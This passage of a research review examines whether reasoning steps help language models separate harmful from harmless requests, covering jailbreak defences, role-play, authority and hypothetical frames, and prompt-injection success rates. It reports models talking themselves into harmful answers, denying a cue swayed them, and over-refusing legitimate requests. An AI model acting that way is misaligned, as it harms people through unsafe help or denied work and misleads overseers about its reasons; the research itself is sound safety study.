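Where reasoning changed the outcome, no model gave both fewer harmful answers and fewer refusals of harmless requests. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning became more compliant, refusing fewer harmless requests but giving more harmful answers. GPT-OSS-20B did the opposite. A more lenient measure, which counted any change in a request's refusal rate, gave much the same results, with Phi-4-Reasoning as a mild exception. Forcing the models to reason for longer than they normally would made little further difference. Reasoning seems to raise or lower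 the threshold for refusing, depending on the model.

A model trained always to reason may behave oddly when it has to answer at once. The comparison therefore shows how much these models depend on their reasoning, but it may not show how a model trained without reasoning would behave.

Ri and colleagues also tested nine defences meant to improve reasoning about safety. They measure attack success as the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse, so the published rates are enough to calculate discrimination (d') and the refusal threshold (c, where lower means readier to refuse). The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B with five of the nine defences. SafePath only adds a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning, while the others involve further training.

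| Defence | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 6.0% | 0.43 | 1.34 |
| SafePath: safety reminder | 31.8% | 13.5% | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| STAR-1: reasoning about policy | 59.0% | 45.5% | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| ThinkSafe: the model's own safe reasoning | 69.1% | 44.6% | 0.63 | −0.18 |
| RAPO: rewards for analysis that fits the risk | 65.3% | 35.0% | 0.78 | 0.00 |
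| STAIR: structured reasoning and preferences | 46.2% | 45.3% | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The threshold moved much more than discrimination did. STAR-1 made the model refuse over four times as many harmful requests but also over seven times as many harmless ones, and d' fell slightly. After STAIR, the model refused harmful and harmless requests at almost the same rate.

Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly trade one error for the other, because none of them lowered both error rates in any model. The defences do somewhat better when measured by d', a less strict standard. If RAPO had only moved Qwen's refusal threshold, the model would have refused about 59% of harmful requests and 42% of harmless ones. It refused 65% and 35%, a modest improvement. In Olmo, RAPO raised d' from about 0.3 to 0.9.

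This evidence has limits. RAPO's training included 300 prompts from WildJailbreak, which also supplied 2,000 of the 2,500 harmful test requests. WildJailbreak has harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, but the test didn't use them, so a model that had learned to distrust the style would appear better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. After RAPO training, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones. Ri and colleagues had to adapt the method for these two models, which may partly explain this.

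### Recognising a danger and answering anyway

Reasoning can also make a harmful answer easier to justify. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe "self-jailbreak", in which a model identifies a request as harmful, then produces reasoning that justifies answering it. They gave reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and divided each model's reasoning into three stages: identifying a risk, analysing it and deciding how to respond.

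In Qwen3-32B, nearly 80% of the harmful answers followed reasoning that had already identified the harm. In DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%. Mao and colleagues sorted these cases by how the model got past its own objection:

| Route to a harmful answer | Share of cases across five models |
|---|---|
| Deciding that a warning would make the answer acceptable | 57% to 59% |
| Reinterpreting the user's purpose as innocent | 37% to 41% |
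| Losing the thread of complicated or contradictory instructions | 2% to 5% |

The second route is a particular problem for intention naming. A model reasoning about why someone wants dangerous information may introduce an innocent frame itself, such as that the person could be a student, even if the prompt never mentions studying.

Mao and colleagues propose a training method called Chain-of-Guardrail, which corrects only the part of the reasoning that went wrong. In one version, the model keeps its original recognition of the risk but rewrites the analysis and decision that followed. In the other, it keeps the whole flawed passage and adds a check at the end, and is trained only on the check and the final answer. When Mao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the flawed passage, the PAIR attack's success rate was 60% instead of 27%, presumably because the model was also learning to make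 the mistake.

The table shows results for Qwen3-32B. SafeKey is an earlier method that trains models to write a key sentence stating whether a request is safe.

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, PAIR | Average score, mathematics, science and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 80.4% | 85.8 |
| SafeKey | 7.3% | 10.4% | 75.0 |
| Chain-of-Guardrail, added check | 8.8% | 23.2% | 83.6 |
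| Chain-of-Guardrail, rewritten analysis | 3.2% | 17.1% | 84.9 |

Both versions greatly reduced harmful answers while reducing general reasoning ability only slightly. But the training requests were all harmful, and the main results don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a lower threshold for refusing. This matters because SafeKey raised Qwen3-8B's over-refusal rate from 6% to 28% in Ri and colleagues' tests.

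The two studies seem to disagree about whether the reasoning affects the decision. Mao and colleagues treat the later reasoning as the cause of the harmful answer, while Ri and colleagues find that changes of direction in the text usually have no effect. Both descriptions could fit the same passage. A model may write that a request is dangerous when it is already very likely to answer, in which case its later excuse explains the decision but doesn't cause it. Mao and colleagues didn't sample answers from the point just after the model noticed the danger, so we can't tell from their results whether it would have refused if it had stopped reasoning there.

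Other evidence suggests that decisions can change late. Ri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yin and colleagues, in which many poorly protected models kept a strong internal signal for refusal through most of their reasoning and lost it shortly before the answer. The probe results don't rule this out, because they show only that the start of the reasoning is informative on average.

### More reasoning and slanted answers

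Extra reasoning doesn't seem to protect models much from slanted prompts either. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, including abortion, the French Revolution and gravity. In each prompt, the user stated a belief and asked a yes/no question about it. In half of them, the user also asked the model to focus on evidence for or against that belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano answered every prompt ten times with medium reasoning and ten times with high.

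When the user requested one-sided evidence at the high setting, Claude's answers followed the requested direction 59% of the time, GPT-5 Nano's 81% and Gemini's 84%. A model that ignored the slant would agree with it about half the time, because the prompts came in opposite pairs. These rates were nearly the same at the medium setting. Even on settled facts, requests to challenge the user's belief sometimes changed the models' answers.

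This is reasonable evidence that going from medium to high reasoning doesn't help, but there was no condition without reasoning, so most of any benefit could already be present at the medium setting. It's also debatable how much of this is bias. Someone who asks for evidence against a belief and then demands a yes or no may be understood as wanting the answer that evidence supports. When users only stated their belief, the three models' answers matched it 50% to 54% of the time, so there was very little bias for reasoning to correct.

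Reasoning helped much more with the arithmetic problems about "less" and "more", which had answers to calculate. When a prompt asks whether the French Revolution harmed society, careful reasoning may only produce better arguments for the side the prompt favours.

### Badly trained or useless?

These results might reflect how developers train reasoning more than what reasoning can do. Models learn to reason about mathematics from problems with checkable answers, so faulty reasoning tends to go unrewarded. Much safety training instead has the model imitate careful-sounding passages, and it can learn to write these without basing its decision on them.

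Some of Ri and colleagues' findings support this reply. When a change of direction in the reasoning significantly affected the answer, the answer moved the way the text suggested in 87% to 98% of cases. The models can evidently act on their reasoning, though they rarely do. Research on ordinary problems also supports the reply, since early internal states often predict the answer to easy questions but are much less informative about hard ones. Reasoning may likewise matter most for requests that are hard to classify.

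The content of the reasoning also seems to matter. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) gave models written rules for particular situations and had them consider the rules for helpfulness, then those for safety, then revise the whole answer. This did better than answering without explicit reasoning about the rules, and removing any of the three steps lowered the scores. By contrast, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which studied models that refuse harmless requests, found that a general cue to think step by step produced only small and inconsistent changes. Models trained on reasons for refusing, without the refusal itself, answered many more of those requests, and the other models still answered fewer when given the cue.

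The reply is therefore plausible but still partly a prediction. Intent-FT is the most encouraging example because it lowered attack success and, in two models, over-refusal. But Yeo and colleagues didn't test whether the stated intention caused the answer, and Ri and colleagues' tests of existing defences give little evidence that training on safe-looking reasoning reliably produces better decisions.

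### Reasoning in frontier models

The models in these experiments are small by current standards, and frontier developers may train reasoning more effectively, but direct comparisons are scarce. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), turning reasoning on or off in Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models changed the share of requests they declined by at most 1.5 percentage points. Reasoning affected some explanations more than the decisions. With reasoning on, the share of Qwen3-32B's refusals that gave no reason fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, while the share that appealed to ethics rose from 75.4% to 82.9%.

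Developers' reports are becoming less useful on this point. In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gave separate results with and without extended thinking, the company's term for reasoning before an answer. Its more recent reports average the two for most safety tests. Claude Opus 4.5 refused slightly more harmless requests with extended thinking, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on that model's report.

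Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, always reasons before it answers. In Anthropic's test, the model without a system prompt gave harmless responses to 94.7% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the system prompt used on Anthropic's website, it gave harmless responses to 99.5% of harmful requests and refused 0.3% of harmless ones. So a model that always reasons can make few errors of either kind, at least on single requests that aren't designed as jailbreaks, but these figures don't show how much the reasoning contributes. Reviewers found that in longer conversations the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set and was still susceptible to some framings that made a harmful request look legitimate.

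Anthropic compares models with and without thinking on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page that the model reads during a task. Prompt injection differs from framing because the attacker adds a new instruction instead of redescribing the user's request, but the comparison also tests whether reasoning helps a model resist misleading text. The table shows how often attacks succeeded without added safeguards. The figures for Opus 4.8 come from Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5. The others come from the Fable 5.1 report, which corrected earlier figures after testers discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" had thinking turned on.

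| Model and task | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 17.4% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, web browsing | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, coding | 0.15% | 0.30% |

When Opus 4.8 used thinking, successful attacks on it fell by more than half in coding but nearly doubled in web browsing. The differences between models are larger than most of the effects of thinking, so other parts of their training probably matter more.

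## Role-play, hypothetical and authority frames compared

Most experiments so far used one kind of frame or averaged over several, so they can't show whether a reflective step helps equally against role-play, hypotheticals and claims of authority. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because these frames don't all change refusal rates in the same direction, and removing a frame should reverse its effect.

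### Claims of authority can raise refusals

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, found that small models refused more often when users mentioned a relevant job, though we might expect them to refuse less. A court might run models of this kind on its own computers to keep cases confidential. The researchers gave four models the same 1,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects from OR-Bench, with and without an opening sentence about the user. One version described the user as a defence lawyer, and another as legal counsel to a national supreme court. They also tried a role-play opening modelled on known jailbreaks. The table shows the share of these requests that each model refused in English.

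| Model | No frame | Lawyer | Supreme court | Role-play jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

Both legal claims clearly raised refusals in every model except Qwen, which rarely refused anything. In Gemma and Apertus, a polite mention of the supreme court led to more refusals than the jailbreak did. The effect varied a lot by language. With the supreme court claim, Llama's refusal rate rose from 16.5% to 53.3% in German. Apertus's rose from 1.4% to 25.1% in French, but only from 1.9% to 3.5% in German.

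The claim of authority may not have caused this. The OR-Bench requests are general questions, so an announcement that the user is a defence lawyer may look out of place. Kucherenko and colleagues reworded the claims and got similar results on one category of requests, but they didn't test an irrelevant claim, such as being a gardener. They partly addressed this problem in a second experiment, which asked the models to extract information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments, a task for which the supreme court claim makes sense. With the claim, Llama's refusals in English rose from 18.8% to 69.0%, while Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing with or without it.

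### Removing the claim

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in larger but older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It studied 2,390 messages from a competition in which students defended computer systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. The models refused 21.8% of the messages that mentioned authorisation, such as being on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. Among messages containing words like "exploit", they refused 50.0% of those that mentioned authorisation and 28.7% of those that didn't.

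The students may have explained themselves more often when asking for something risky, which would produce the same difference. Campbell and colleagues therefore had a model rewrite the messages to remove the authorisation but keep the technical content. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

Deleting a credential is close to a restatement step that replaces the original request and targets a single frame. Honest users got more help when their true credentials were deleted, but the evidence is thin. The overall refusal rate implies that only about 140 messages mentioned authorisation, so refusals fell by roughly a dozen. Models also sometimes answer on a second try what they refused on the first, so rerunning the unchanged messages would have been a useful comparison. The refusal counts are rough because the program that labelled responses found refusals in 50% of a sample where human raters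 found them in 35%.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may signal that a request is sensitive, or that models may have learned that attackers often invent credentials. If the second explanation is right, the distrust is sensible for attackers but also affects honest professionals, because a model usually can't check the claim. The test included no harmful requests, so we also can't tell whether removing the claim would have made the models more willing to help attackers.

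### Institutional wording without a claim

Words about institutions don't necessarily have an effect by themselves. For *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) wrote 653 messages about emotional difficulties, each in six versions, and gave them to seven small open models. They measured how often a model inferred more from a message than the user had written, for instance by hinting at a diagnosis. The table shows how each frame changed the odds of this, calculated from the published regression coefficients.

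| Frame | Odds relative to the plain message |
|---|---|
| Mentions a mental health support setting | 1.03 |
| Mentions worry about the consequences | 2.2 |
| Presents the user as seeking psychologically informed guidance | 2.8 |
| Presents the user as trying to understand the feeling | 3.1 |
| Rewrites the message as a clinical note | 6.1 |

Only the institutional wording had no statistically significant effect. This doesn't contradict the legal and cybersecurity studies, because the user in that version doesn't claim any credential and over-interpretation is a different outcome from refusal. The last row is more relevant to restatement. Its clinical note about a patient's "emotional uncertainty" is a third-person restatement that a second model might well produce, and it had the largest effect of all, so a neutral-sounding summary can still be a strong frame.

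### Roles and purposes

*DeflectBench* shows how much a role with an innocent purpose can lower refusals. Its 23,990 responses come from four models asked to write fallacious replies to 80 claims. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 refused at most about 1% of the time under any frame. The table gives refusal rates for the other two models under four of the seven frames.

| Frame | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
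|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| The model is a debate coach making examples for students | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| The user is running a political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% |
| The user states an intention to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% |

Refusal rates varied little from claim to claim. Averaged over models and prompts, they ranged from 19.3% to 30.3% across the 80 claims, which included plain facts, political disputes and the statement that the Earth is flat. Refusals depended more on the kind of fallacy requested. Outside the coaching frame, Claude and GPT-5.5 refused to write personal attacks much more often than other fallacies, perhaps partly because the prompts for personal attacks named a target.

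The near-zero refusal rate under the coaching frame may not be a failure, because between 89% and 99% of those responses named the fallacy they contained, as a teacher's example should. A restatement that kept only the request for a personal attack would remove the teaching purpose, which is the reason to label the attack as a fallacy. The frames also changed the role, purpose and format of the answer at the same time, so the test can't show which of these changes lowered refusals.

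Role-play jailbreaks may work differently, because they can leave a harmful request explicit. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) compared matched harmful and harmless requests. It found that models' internal activity still distinguished the two while processing the request, but that the difference weakened just before the answer began. When the researchers reversed some of the internal changes that role-play had caused, the models refused again. If role-play disrupts the link between recognising harm and refusing, a step that only helps a model recognise harm may add little protection.

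### When a hypothetical becomes real

There is much less evidence about hypothetical frames. *DeflectBench* doesn't include them, and neither do the legal, cybersecurity and mental health studies. The closest test is in *VirtualCrime* (2026), a benchmark in which models plan crimes inside a simulation. It reverses the usual experiment by adding claims that the plans will be carried out in reality and that the model is responsible for them.

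With both claims added, Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate rose from 4.5% to 73.2%. Six models from other developers never refused under any condition. This could mean that Claude had complied more often because it took the scenario to be a simulation, while the other models would have complied anyway. But the change also added a claim of responsibility, so Claude's 69-point gap can't be attributed to the hypothetical frame alone.

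Oddly, the models' refusals did not match their own assessments. With both claims present, DeepSeek-R1 rated the claim about reality as credible in 96.4% of runs but never refused, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever rated it as credible but refused most of the time. Asking a model whether a scenario is real could therefore produce an accurate statement without affecting its answer.

Mao and colleagues found that a model's own reasoning can also make a request look innocent. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful patterns in models' reasoning, has a category for passages that recast a harmful request as hypothetical, fictional or educational.

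### Pushing a choice in both directions

These studies mostly measure whether a frame raises or lowers refusals. For choices between two options, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, used a more informative design. They gave each model the same choice three times: without any added cue, with a cue favouring option A, and with a matching cue favouring option B. They measured the strength of a cue as

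s(A) = log-odds of choosing A with the cue for A − log-odds of choosing A without a cue

and likewise for B. A positive value means the model moved the way the cue pushed it. A negative value means the cue backfired.

A small pilot with GPT-5.2, the study's only test of an authority frame, shows why both directions matter. The model had to choose between treating patients who arrived by private ambulance from a wealthy area and patients who came on foot from a bus station.

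| Cue | Choices favouring the patients on foot |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| The chief of emergency medicine prefers the patients on foot | 81% |
| The chief of emergency medicine prefers the ambulance patients | 88% |

GPT-5.2 seemed to favour the poorer group whenever anyone expressed a preference, whatever that preference was. Without such a cue, it had looked almost perfectly neutral, so perhaps the cue drew attention to the difference in wealth. A researcher who tested only the first of the chief's preferences would conclude that the model deferred to medical authority, while one who tested only the other would conclude that it defied authority.

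The main experiment tested five model families, with and without reasoning, on three tasks. In the triage task, models chose which of two groups to save from death. The second task used BBQ, the stereotype questions from the DeFrame experiments, but without the option of answering "unknown". The third used everyday moral dilemmas. The seven kinds of cue included the user's preference, an emotional appeal, a survey result, three worked examples and role-play. Role-play meant telling the model it was a member of one of the groups, which is much milder than a jailbreak.

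On average, a cue moved choices by 15 percentage points in triage, 18 on BBQ and 12 in the dilemmas. In about 40% of the triage and BBQ cases that looked neutral without a cue, the model was significantly easier to push one way than the other. Cues that backfired accounted for 17.7% of the significant effects in triage and 10.5% on BBQ. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, that share was about three quarters on both tasks.

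Blandfort and colleagues also asked some models, after they had chosen, whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them. In 78% of the cases involving a significant backfire, the model identified the cue and denied that it had affected the choice. That is discouraging for any remedy that relies on a model noticing its frame, although asking before the choice might have had a different effect.

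### Less social pressure, more influence from examples

Some cues had a weaker effect when models reasoned before choosing, and others had a stronger one. The table shows the change for each group of cues in log-odds.

| Cue | Triage | BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, emotional appeal and user preference | −65% | −5% to −26% |
| Three worked examples | +223% | +251% |

Reasoning reduced the effect of the social cues by about two thirds in triage but changed it little on BBQ. It more than tripled the effect of the worked examples on both tasks. An experiment with only social cues would have missed this shift in susceptibility and made reasoning look like a general protection. On BBQ, the total influence of the cues increased in three of the four models that could be compared.

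The written reasoning suggests why. Models often dismissed a user's preference as an improper reason for choosing whom to save, but treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule. When the examples favoured right-handed people, for instance, Grok looked for a hypothesis under which right-handed people would be more valuable. A more careful search for the rule would presumably strengthen this effect.

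Following examples isn't always a mistake, because someone who supplies three solved cases often wants the fourth handled the same way. Role-play produced a significant change on BBQ in only 25% of conditions, compared with 72% for the examples, so there was little effect for reasoning to remove. The models also reasoned at a low setting, and in the everyday dilemmas reasoning didn't clearly reduce the cues' influence overall.

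Jailbreaks built from examples were among the least successful attacks against Intention Analysis, so it is hard to conclude that reasoning makes models more vulnerable to them.

### Safety reasoning, frame by frame

*Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports its jailbreak results separately for each frame. The researchers trained two models to summarise the user's intention and decide whether the request fell into a harmful category before answering or refusing. The training requests included versions with role-play and several kinds of persuasion. The researchers compared this method with adding safety instructions, in three formats, without training, and with the same training without the written analysis.

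The table gives attack success rates. Judging by their names, the two endorsement frames present an authority or expert as supporting the request, which isn't quite the same as a user claiming to be one.

| Model and frame | No defence | Added instructions | Trained without analysis | Trained with analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, role-play | 72% | 8% to 17% | 1% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B, authority endorsement | 15% | 2% to 12% | 2% | 1% |
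| Mistral-7B, expert endorsement | 13% | 8% to 11% | 1% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, role-play | 14% | 4% to 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, authority endorsement | 14% | 0% to 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, expert endorsement | 9% | 1% to 10% | 1% | 0% |

In Mistral, the added instructions seem to have worked best on role-play. Averaged over the three formats, they removed 84% of successful role-play attacks but only 44% of those using authority endorsement. In Llama, they removed 45% of successful role-play attacks and 69% of those using authority endorsement. Mistral's reduction for role-play was large in large part because role-play succeeded so often without a defence. With the instructions, attacks using either frame succeeded close to 10% of the time in Mistral. In these results, reflection did not handle any frame consistently better than the others.

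The format of the instruction mattered as much as the frame. The step-by-step version worked best of the three against authority endorsement for Mistral (2%) and worst for Llama (8%). A developer who tested one version on one model could easily be wrong about which frames it protects against.

Training nearly eliminated all three kinds of attack, whether or not the models wrote an analysis. The differences of a point or two in the last columns are too small to interpret. When Yang and colleagues trained models to write the analysis but left framed requests out of the training, attacks using these frames succeeded between 1% and 5% of the time, so either the analysis or practice with framed requests was nearly enough on its own. The analysis made a clearer difference against other attacks. In Mistral, for example, it reduced the success rate of harmful requests translated into French from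 12% to 1%.

The test may overstate the benefit of the training because the examples used to write the framed requests came from the same collection as the test prompts. It also lacks harmless requests in the same frames, so a model that refused everything would do well on it. When Yang and colleagues left the harmless examples out of the training in another experiment, attack success fell to zero on all three frames, but so did the models' scores in mathematics and general knowledge, because the models had learned to refuse everything. The full training preserved most of those scores, but they don't measure over-refusal.

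### The comparison nobody has made

No published experiment seems to combine a restatement step with all three frames on matched harmful and harmless requests. Such an experiment would test each request in four versions (plain, role-play, hypothetical and authority), with and without the step. Counting harmful and harmless requests separately, that makes 16 conditions, a modest number for an automated test. Researchers could then calculate d', which measures how well the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, for each frame.

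Existing studies each supply part of this comparison. Chowdhury and colleagues used matched requests in role-play but no restatement step. Yang and colleagues tested a reflective step on role-play and endorsements, but used only harmful requests in those frames. Campbell and colleagues removed claims of authorisation, but only from harmless requests. Combining their results would mean comparing across different models, prompts and definitions of refusal. This would be particularly risky for authority frames, because a credential makes some models refuse more harmless requests, while an expert's endorsement helps some harmful requests succeed.

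*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* has some indirect evidence that making a request more explicit can help, even without mentioning safety. When the researchers added the facts that a request would otherwise conceal, refusals rose from 49% to 65%. Stating the requester's motive raised them from 55% to 63%. Models recognised over 94% of the rewritten requests as misconduct, so recognising misconduct evidently wasn't enough to make them refuse. But the researchers supplied the facts and motives, whereas a model restating a request would have to infer them and might get them wrong.

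The gap in evidence is widest for hypothetical frames. Several of the jailbreak defences in earlier sections were tested against attacks with fictional settings, but those attacks usually also gave the model a role. *VirtualCrime* varies whether a task is real but has no restatement step. A fair test would include honest hypotheticals, such as a philosophy student's thought experiment, alongside harmful requests in the same form.
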